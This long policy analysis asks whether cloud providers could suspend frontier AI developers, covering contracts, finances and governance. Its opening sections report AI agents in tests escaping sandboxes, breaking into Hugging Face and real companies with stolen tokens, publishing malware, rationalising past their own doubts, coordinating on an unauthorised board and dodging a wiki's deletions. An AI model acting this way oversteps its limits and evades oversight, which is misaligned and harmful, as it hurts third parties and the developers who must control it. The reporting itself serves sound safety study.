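The most serious break-in happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells a version of.

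Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, put the number of agents at about 1,200 for 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI counted as the incident.

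OpenAI's report also describes earlier episodes, some of them in training runs. On 13 May, an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, so it tried to get it with a Hugging Face user's access token (a kind of password), which was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents in another research project used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models they were attacking fictional companies in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published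 malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions during a training run and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's report on that run.

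| Incident | Training or evaluation? | Whose machines? | Who stopped the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed Hugging Face token, May | Training | OpenAI's research environment, provider not named | No stop reported |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Evaluation | OpenAI's research environment, provider not named | OpenAI |
| Three organisations, from April | Evaluation | Test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator, provider not named | Anthropic, although one model ended its own attack |
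| Questions to a chatbot, September | Training | OpenAI's training environment, provider not named | OpenAI |

### Which customer would be responsible?

A provider can enforce its policy only against its own customers, so it matters who rented the machines. OpenAI's report says that agents gained control of part of its "public cloud environment" on 19 July. This means some of the affected infrastructure was rented, but OpenAI doesn't say from whom. Microsoft is one candidate. It remained OpenAI's lead cloud provider after the two companies revised their partnership in April, according to MarketBeat's *AI Security Breaches Raise New Risks for Microsoft and Amazon’s Agent Push*. Amazon and Oracle also supply OpenAI with computing power. MarketBeat, which writes for investors, adds that neither developer's disclosure indicates a breach of other customers' systems on Azure or AWS.

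Anthropic's case is more complicated because Irregular supplied the test environment. If Irregular rented the machines from a cloud provider, then Irregular, as the customer, would have been responsible for the attacks. Suspending Irregular would have put little pressure on Anthropic, which could have hired another evaluator.

An agent's model can also run on AI chips in one place while the commands it issues run on an ordinary server somewhere else. Anthropic may have run Claude on one supplier's chips while Claude operated Irregular's machines at another supplier. The first supplier could then argue that Anthropic had used its service for the attack, even though the attack traffic came from someone else's network. The acceptable-use policies don't specifically address this situation.

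A similar problem arises when a government runs the test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In one, the model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. The institute thought a lack of clear instructions about using the internet might have contributed. If the institute had rented the machines itself, a provider enforcing its policy would have had to act against the British government rather than OpenAI.

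### Does the security clause require intent?

OpenAI says it didn't intend its agents' actions, and Anthropic believed it was running a simulation. Whether this would excuse either company depends on how one reads the clause.

AWS has the broadest rule, a ban on violating the security of any computer or network. The rule could apply only when a customer sets out to attack somebody, or it could apply whenever a customer's use leads to a break-in, in which case the one at Hugging Face would be enough. The second reading seems somewhat better because the rule doesn't mention intent. AWS's Responsible AI Policy bans only "intentional" disinformation, so AWS evidently specifies intent when it wants to. Microsoft's ban on unauthorised access also raises the question of whether intent is required.

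Google's policy would be harder to apply, because an attack on Hugging Face from Google's machines would have to count as malware or illegal activity. Computer-crime laws usually require intent, so a developer that had lost control of its agents would have a stronger case that the attack was not illegal.

The developer's knowledge probably matters more than the agents' reasoning, because the provider's contract is with the developer. Still, some of that reasoning looks bad. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on.

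OpenAI staff had noticed problems before July's break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, other staff found that agents had taken control of software that OpenAI used to supply its test machines. The staff took the software offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

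Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A provider could therefore argue that OpenAI was careless, even if it meant no harm. If AWS were judging OpenAI's willingness to comply, the restart on 7 July would count against the company and the later shutdown would count in its favour.

AWS's standard terms also let it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to a third party, regardless of intent. If AWS hosted any of this work and the developer's negotiated contract kept that right, AWS could probably have suspended the machines involved.

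The September incident is a weaker case under any of the policies. The agent got past OpenAI's own restrictions, but it apparently only asked the outside chatbot questions, which anyone could do. AWS's rule, read literally, covers "any" network, including the customer's own, but a customer that is both the offender and the victim is unlikely to report itself.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes a borderline case from 2026, in which OpenAI agents left messages on a German wiki, including advice on getting round their restrictions. When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". If anyone could edit the wiki, the posts were arguably closer to spam than to a break-in, though they still made work for an administrator who had nothing to do with OpenAI.

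### Who stopped the work?

OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as an ordinary customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, after a separate alert about activity on its own systems, and then stopped the hacking test. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

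Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes this more broadly as a temporary halt in training.

In September, OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that it had fixed the gap and done further security tests. It also said it wouldn't resume training that model.

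These pauses affected frontier training more directly than anything a cloud provider did to Parler, Civitai or the Israeli military unit. They were also easier for the developers to accept than a suspension would have been. OpenAI chose which models to stop and set its own conditions for restarting them. If a provider had suspended OpenAI's account, it might have cut off unrelated research or ChatGPT customers.

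Some of the affected organisations did act. The security systems of PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language, automatically removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them. OpenAI's agents also broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, a smaller cloud company. Modal confirmed to OpenAI that Modal's platform itself wasn't compromised.

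It is unclear whether the developers' cloud providers could have noticed anything. Providers mostly learn about abuse from complaints, and by 30 July neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had detected the break-ins. Hugging Face was better placed to complain, because it had found the internet address of one of OpenAI's systems during its investigation and could in principle have reported it to the system's host. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention any such report.

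### What did the cloud providers say?

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have announced that it investigated, warned or suspended OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents. The developers' accounts of them don't show whether Google, Oracle or CoreWeave did anything.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, commented on the wider problem in October. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes him as saying that companies "must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start". He wanted an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. His advice was for businesses that deploy AI, and he did not offer to pause or shut down models run by developers that rent Azure's machines. In September, Microsoft's AI researchers published principles that limit how the company develops its own most advanced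 models, which is separate from policing its customers.

Amazon was reportedly worried about one of its customers, Anthropic, before any of these incidents became public. TechCentral's *Amazon CEO flagged Anthropic AI risks to Washington* quotes a source as saying that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior US officials in June. The government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of those models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Amazon wouldn't confirm that it had spoken to officials. A spokesman said governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

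If Amazon keeps such conversations secret, it might well keep a warning to a customer secret too. Any of the providers could have demanded an explanation, restricted a few test accounts or insisted on stronger isolation without making it public. A suspension large enough to interrupt ChatGPT or Claude would have been much harder to hide, so any action a provider took was probably small.

Providers also had a reasonable case for leaving the developers alone. OpenAI had stopped the July test before it announced its part in the break-in, and Anthropic had stopped its evaluations a week before it published anything. Unless the providers found out earlier, a suspension would mainly have punished the developers for attacks that were already over. A provider could have intervened more usefully in early July, when OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over part of its own systems and was about to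 restart the tests. But the standard policies didn't require OpenAI to tell its provider.

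## Can a provider afford to cut off a frontier developer?

A large cloud provider could probably survive cutting off Anthropic or OpenAI, but the cost would depend heavily on whether the developer had seriously breached its contract. If it had, the developer might still owe fees for the months in which it couldn't use the machines. If it hadn't, the provider could lose one of its biggest customers and face a very expensive lawsuit.

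Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 and so had to tell investors what it owed its suppliers. The main document is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October and amended a week later.

### What the contracts allow

The published terms mostly cover when Anthropic can leave its suppliers, rather than when they can suspend it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, it can't cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach, a violation serious enough to undermine the deal. The newsletter writer Sean (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the breach must be "uncured", so Amazon would normally get a chance to fix it. Microsoft's contract has a similar exception and also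 lets Anthropic drop any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

The word "non-cancellable" probably describes only Anthropic's obligations, while other clauses cover Amazon's right to suspend or terminate. If it also bound Amazon, Amazon could not drop a customer that never paid, and no supplier would sign that. Even a contract that neither side could cancel might allow a suspension, because a provider can cut off a customer's access for a month without ending the contract.

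Those other clauses matter most for this question. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, picks out financing terms from them, such as the interest on chip loans. It is still unclear from press accounts of the filing whether the cloud contracts include the standard acceptable-use policy, how much notice a provider must give, or how long Anthropic would have to fix a breach.

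The October version of Anthropic's IPO filing left out the total of its spending commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found many of the more interesting financial figures blank. The amended version gave the total commitments as about $895.4 billion.

If the contracts include the acceptable-use policy, Amazon would have a fairly good legal case for cutting off Anthropic after a break-in like those of 2026, but a poor one if it simply thought a training run was too dangerous.

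OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker that also rents out computing power, shows how favorable the terms a large customer gets from a small supplier can be. According to the *Risk Factors* section of Cerebras's 2026 share prospectus, OpenAI lent the company $1 billion to expand. If the contract ends for any reason other than OpenAI's "material uncured breach", Cerebras may have to repay the outstanding balance immediately, with interest.

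OpenAI has far more power over Cerebras than Cerebras has over OpenAI. Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, so the full loan was worth about two years of sales. If Cerebras ended the contract over a minor breach, or a serious one that OpenAI had already fixed, it could lose a customer that it expects to provide a substantial portion of its revenue over the next several years, and have to find up to $1 billion at the same time. OpenAI, by contrast, can end part or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers capacity late or its service fails too often. The contract also stops Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's named competitors.

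### What each side has promised

Anthropic's commitments to the three biggest cloud providers grew while it was preparing to sell shares. The table shows the minimum it must pay each provider. CNA reported the draft figures from a confidential version of the prospectus, and Sean calculated the yearly averages.

| Provider | September draft | October filing | November amendment | Period | Average per year |
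|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | $276.2 billion | | About $34 billion |

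These are spending commitments, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's and Amazon's contracts require a "true-up" payment for any shortfall. For example, if Anthropic used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would have to pay Amazon the other $20 billion.

The providers can't count the money as revenue until they deliver the capacity. Until then it is part of their backlog, the total value of signed orders they haven't yet fulfilled. Amazon reported a backlog of about $578 billion for AWS at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of it. That is a large share for one customer, but AWS would still have most of its orders if Anthropic left.

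Microsoft and Oracle have depended more heavily on OpenAI than Amazon has on Anthropic. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and in January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. The press reported in September 2025 that Oracle's contract with OpenAI was worth about $300 billion over five years, which was more than half of Oracle's backlog at the time. These shares may have changed, because Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in April 2026. But if they are still roughly right, either provider would find it much harder to threaten OpenAI than Amazon would to threaten Anthropic.

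OpenAI depended on Microsoft at least as much. It had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI didn't publish the accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers. A suspension in 2025 could therefore have taken much of ChatGPT offline, and would have deprived Microsoft of roughly $17 billion a year.

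The three cloud providers also resell Claude and keep a fee from each sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through these sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That share was about $7.8 billion. A provider in a dispute with Anthropic would risk losing its fees, and Anthropic could lose a sales channel as well as a supplier.

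### Working through a 90-day suspension

Suppose Amazon believes that Anthropic has broken the acceptable-use policy, so for 90 days it suspends every machine that Anthropic rents from it. Amazon tries to keep selling Claude through Bedrock during the suspension.

Outsiders don't know how much of Anthropic's work runs at Amazon, so this example assumes a quarter. That seems reasonable because Anthropic's payments to Amazon average $11.0 billion a year, or about $2.7 billion over 90 days, which is about 27% of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The average could mislead, though, because payments probably start lower and rise as Amazon delivers more machines.

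| Amazon's possible loss | If Anthropic was in serious breach | If it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for the 90 days | Probably none, as Anthropic still owes them | About $2.7 billion |
| The rest of the contract | None, if the contract continues | Up to about $107 billion, if Anthropic cancels |
| Fees from selling Claude | Up to about $1.4 billion, if sales stop | The same |
| Value of Amazon's stake | Over $10 billion for each 10% fall in the share price | The same |
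| Damages | None | Extra cost of replacement machines, and perhaps lost sales |

If Amazon is right about the breach, lost fees are its smallest concern, because a suspension doesn't by itself reduce the minimum Anthropic has committed to spend. A justified suspension therefore costs the provider less than it would with an ordinary customer, who stops paying when it stops using the service.

A wrongful suspension could be very expensive for the same reason. If Amazon had no right to suspend and refused to restore access, Anthropic could argue that this was an uncured material breach, which would let it end the contract. Amazon would be risking most of $110 billion on its lawyers' reading of a clause. It would presumably restore access if it began to lose the argument, so losing the full $107 billion is the worst case. Still, a cautious lawyer would tell Amazon to suspend only if Anthropic's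 breach was obvious.

The estimate for Claude sales is rougher. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, and the fees it paid to its sales partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion. At the same ratio, its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have earned those partners about $2.8 billion. If Amazon got half, it would have about $1.4 billion at risk each quarter. Amazon could avoid this loss by suspending only the machines Anthropic rents, as long as Anthropic didn't respond by withdrawing Claude from Bedrock.

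Amazon would also have a lot of idle chips. It has dedicated its Rainier data-centre campus to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint. Demand for computing power was high in late 2026, so Amazon could probably rent out ordinary Nvidia machines at a good price. Its own Trainium chips would take longer to rent out because many new customers would have to adapt their software. And if Amazon planned to let Anthropic back after 90 days, it couldn't offer the machines to anyone else on a long contract. It could use them to train its own Nova models, but this would look very bad in court.

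Idle machines would be a bigger problem for smaller providers than for AWS, which can spread the loss over a far larger business. Cerebras warns investors that it pays for data centres on long contracts with little right to end them, while many of its customers sign shorter ones. If a customer left, Cerebras would have to resell the capacity quickly.

After the loss of the contract, Amazon's largest cost might be the fall in the value of its stake in Anthropic. At the $83 price of Anthropic's share offering, that stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost Amazon over $10 billion on paper, almost as much as Anthropic has promised to pay it in an average year. A larger fall is quite possible if investors think Anthropic might lose its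 other suppliers too. Amazon wouldn't have to sell at the lower price, though, and the shares might recover once the dispute was over.

Google's stake was also worth more than $100 billion, so Google would suffer a similar loss without having done anything. But it might also gain by renting replacement chips to Anthropic, so part of the business Amazon gave up could go to a competitor.

Damages are harder to estimate. If replacement machines cost 50% more than Amazon's, the extra cost for 90 days would be about $1.4 billion. Anthropic could also claim for sales lost during the suspension. Cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability and exclude lost profits, so Anthropic might win and still recover only part of its loss.

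### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic would have to decide which work to cut. If it protected service to its customers and took all the lost machines from training, research and its own use of Claude, which make up at least 66% of its compute spending, that work would lose almost 40% of its machines. If it cut everything equally and its sales fell in proportion, it would lose about $4.2 billion of revenue in a quarter like the third quarter of 2026.

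People who want cloud providers to restrain frontier training would presumably prefer the first outcome, because it would slow the development of new models without interrupting many customers. But Anthropic would choose for its own reasons. It might stop safety research before it stopped a training run, and Amazon's suspension wouldn't prevent it from continuing that run on another provider's machines.

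Anthropic would also have a strong reason to keep its customers happy. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company has signed firm long-term contracts with its suppliers but mostly weak ones with its customers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If Claude became slow or unreliable for three months, some of these companies would switch to a rival and might not come back.

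Anthropic could afford to pay both Amazon's fees and a second supplier's higher prices for a while. It had about $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, and $69.8 billion of its commitments were due in the following 12 months. The same suspension would be much more likely to destroy a small developer with only a few months of cash.

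After a cutoff, Anthropic would need longer to find replacement machines than to find the money for them. It usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When demand recently exceeded its supply, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than it pays under its long contracts. That is more than Amazon's average fee for 90 days, so Anthropic could perhaps replace a good part of the lost capacity within weeks or months. But it couldn't count on this, because it had already bought that capacity to meet ordinary demand, and less might be available next time.

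A smaller suspension would do less harm to both companies. Amazon could switch off only the accounts involved in a breach, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit, and leave the rest of Anthropic's work alone. This would be a sensible response to a badly run hacking test, for example. But it would put much less pressure on a developer that didn't want to change its plans, because the developer could move the affected work to its remaining machines and delay something less important.

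### Could the developer move?

A developer with several suppliers could move its work, but with difficulty. Anthropic already uses four families of chips, yet it told investors that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make the workloads less efficient. Software tuned for one kind of chip normally runs worse on another until engineers retune it.

A training run in progress would be harder to move to another provider than a chatbot. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model so they can restart from the last copy if something fails. A developer whose only copies were stored with the provider that cut it off might have to start again, or wait for a court to give it access. A careful developer would keep copies elsewhere, but it would still need a large block of connected chips in one place, and it might have to change the run to suit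 a different kind of chip.

Anthropic is buying more alternative computing capacity. TheZvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on more of Google's TPU chips, which Google and other providers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. These orders will help Anthropic survive a dispute in 2029, but they would help little in the first weeks of a suspension in 2026.

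Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for advanced chips, and Anthropic says that TSMC has sometimes been unable to meet demand. Switching from one chip design to another doesn't create more chips, so in a shortage a developer's ability to move depends on someone else having machines to spare.

Amazon's hold over Anthropic will probably weaken over time. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. Amazon's $11.0 billion would be about a tenth of that, compared with the quarter or so assumed in the example. The comparison is crude, since $11.0 billion is a minimum and Anthropic might buy more. But if the orders arrive as planned, Anthropic could work around a 90-day suspension by one provider without serious harm to its research.

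If the AI business slowed down, Anthropic could find spare machines much more easily but would have more trouble paying for its commitments. Losing the contract would also hurt Amazon more, because it couldn't easily rent the idle chips to somebody else. A provider's threat to cut off a developer is therefore strongest during a shortage, when the developer has few alternatives and the provider has other customers waiting.

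### Developers that own their machines

Google, SpaceXAI and Meta do their main training runs on their own machines, so no outside cloud provider can switch those runs off. These companies depend on others for chips and electricity. But a chipmaker that sells a chip outright normally loses control over what the buyer computes with it, and electricity companies have no acceptable-use policies for AI.

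A developer that owns some machines and rents others can also choose which work to run on each. If a cloud provider restricted training, Meta could train on its own machines and run the finished models on rented ones. The provider would then have enforced its rule without stopping the training run.

Companies don't usually publish how many AI chips they own, so their shares of the world's computing power are hard to establish, but spending gives a rough idea. Meta's $600 billion data-centre plan averages $200 billion a year, almost six times the yearly average that Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Meta's covers buildings and work other than AI training, but they suggest that a rule covering only developers who rent computing power would miss a large part of the industry.

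Up to $397 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments is with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which all train competing models. A provider could use its rules to stop Anthropic from developing the next Claude while continuing to develop its own models. Unless the provider applied the same standard to itself, the suspension would mostly change which company reached the same capabilities first.

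Anthropic's direct leases of chips weaken the cloud providers' hold further. Its equipment leases connected with Broadcom come to about $161.2 billion, or 18% of its total commitments, while the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 31%. Because neither side can cancel the leases except after a default, the lessor presumably couldn't take the chips back just because it disliked a training run. (A lease could still restrict how the customer uses the equipment, as many do.)

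The companies that rent out the buildings and supply the power would also have some influence over these chips, but they are poorly placed to judge a training run. A landlord can see that a building is using a lot of power, but it has even less access to the work inside than a cloud provider does, and usually no expertise in AI.

### How seriously to take Anthropic's warning

Anthropic prominently warns investors that it depends on suppliers that compete with it. It told them that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, that the three companies could favour their own AI models, and that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". A supplier that knows what Anthropic charges could undercut its prices, even without restricting its access to computing power.

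The warning is weak evidence that any of them intends to restrict Anthropic. American prospectuses list almost everything that could go wrong, partly because investors may sue over a risk that the company hid. Anthropic also had an incentive to disclose the danger in advance, and none to say how unlikely it was. The warning is better evidence that Anthropic couldn't quickly replace a large supplier, because figures in the filing support that claim.

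Anthropic also told investors that its ties to the three companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny, which makes a suspension riskier for the provider. Suppose Microsoft cut off Anthropic over a safety rule a month before releasing a rival to Claude. Antitrust regulators would want to know why, and Microsoft would need records showing that it had treated other customers the same way.

Anthropic also warned of price rises and smaller allocations. Either is much more plausible than a 90-day suspension, because the provider wouldn't need to prove a breach and would risk less of its own investment. The provider might not be able to do either under an existing contract, where Anthropic has presumably negotiated prices and quantities in advance. It would have more freedom when Anthropic asked for extra machines, as Anthropic did when buying the $5 billion of short-term capacity.

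## How else do providers influence frontier developers?

A cloud provider can influence a developer without threatening to suspend it, by investing in the company, writing conditions into the contract, or choosing who gets scarce chips. There is good evidence that providers have affected how fast developers grow, which hardware they use and where they sell their models. The evidence on safety practice is much more limited, consisting mainly of a review board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together and a social-media post by Elon Musk.

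### What the partnership contracts contain

The most detailed public account of these contracts comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the three providers had reportedly invested about $24 billion in the two developers.

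The developers had to spend a large part of that money on the investor's cloud, which FTC staff called circular spending. If a provider invests $4 billion and most of it comes back as cloud fees, the provider risks less and gains a customer that can't easily switch clouds. The providers also received shares and a claim on some of the developers' revenue. In some cases they got exclusive rights, or a chance to influence the developer through board seats and consultation.

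Providers can also learn much more about a developer's work through partnership contracts than through ordinary cloud contracts. FTC staff found that providers received data on model performance, finances and future computing needs, and that some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's companies. An engineer working alongside a developer's employees could learn things about a training run that no one could infer from a bill. FTC staff worried that providers might use such information to build competing products.

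None of the key terms that FTC staff listed is a safety condition, such as a duty to test a model before training continues. The FTC asked about oversight rights and decisions on new product releases, so the study might well have found a formal safety veto if one existed. But the study was about competition, its evidence from the companies stopped in September 2024, and the staff withheld confidential details, so the public report could have missed or omitted a safety clause.

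### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and began an exclusive partnership with it, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI trained its models on Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft could use the results in its own products. The arrangement determined where OpenAI got its computing power and which cloud company could resell its models. It didn't let Microsoft run OpenAI, which could still sell directly to Microsoft's potential customers. The Wall Street Journal described this position as "influence without control", according to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*.

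The partnership also produced the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that reviewed new models before release. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies had set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks, including through tests in which experts tried to make it misbehave. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also did its own safety review of each product that used a model.

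This is the clearest documented case of a cloud provider taking a formal part in a frontier developer's safety decisions. But the arrangement covered release and deployment, and Microsoft did not mention any power to stop a training run or give an example of a model that the board had blocked or delayed.

A New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, later reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. If the account is right, the provider skipped the safety check and the developer objected, which is the opposite of what people who want providers to restrain developers would hope for.

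OpenAI's leadership may also have tried to avoid a review. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass a safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls it an internal board, so it may not have been the joint Deployment Safety Board. The joint board clearly changed OpenAI's procedures, but there is little public evidence that it made any particular model safer.

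Microsoft's influence was more visible in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, dismissed Altman. Within days Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who followed him, as Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman* recounts. Hundreds of employees signed a petition, and Altman soon returned. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft hadn't pressed the board to restore him, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. But the offer must have made the employees' threat to leave more believable. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024.

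OpenAI's need for more computing power gradually ended Microsoft's exclusivity. In January 2025, on the day OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI rent capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it.

Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI could now also run more of its products on other clouds, but not the API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The next month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS, according to Index.vn. OpenAI evidently wanted more capacity than Microsoft alone was supplying, so the earlier restrictions may well have slowed it down.

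The remaining restrictions soon caused a dispute. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, on conditions that included exclusive hosting of some new OpenAI technology. Microsoft immediately disputed AWS's exclusivity and, according to Index.vn, was reportedly considering legal action by March. The dispute was about who could sell OpenAI's products, and neither provider is known to have asked for anything on safety.

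Under a settlement Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one, and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. New products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, so the change mattered more for sales than for training.

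The April announcement doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, and it is unclear whether the board still meets. The best-documented conditions on OpenAI's governance came from state officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the 2025 restructuring, and an agreement with California left OpenAI's non-profit foundation in control and required it to add a director who didn't sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site critical of the company, notes that OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The site argues that one more independent director out of 11 is far too few.

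### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but they have much less say over the company than their stakes suggest. The table combines press accounts of Anthropic's share prospectus, including Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) and Mint, with Rijo's account of the prospectus's exhibits.

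| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake after the November 2026 listing | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Votes attached to the shares | None | None |
| Cap on ownership | 12% | 14.99% |
| Further money | Option to invest $20 billion; up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion stages | Up to $30 billion, partly met by buying $10 billion of shares at the listing |
| Known conditions on funding | Computing-capacity milestones for the staged financing | Revenue targets |

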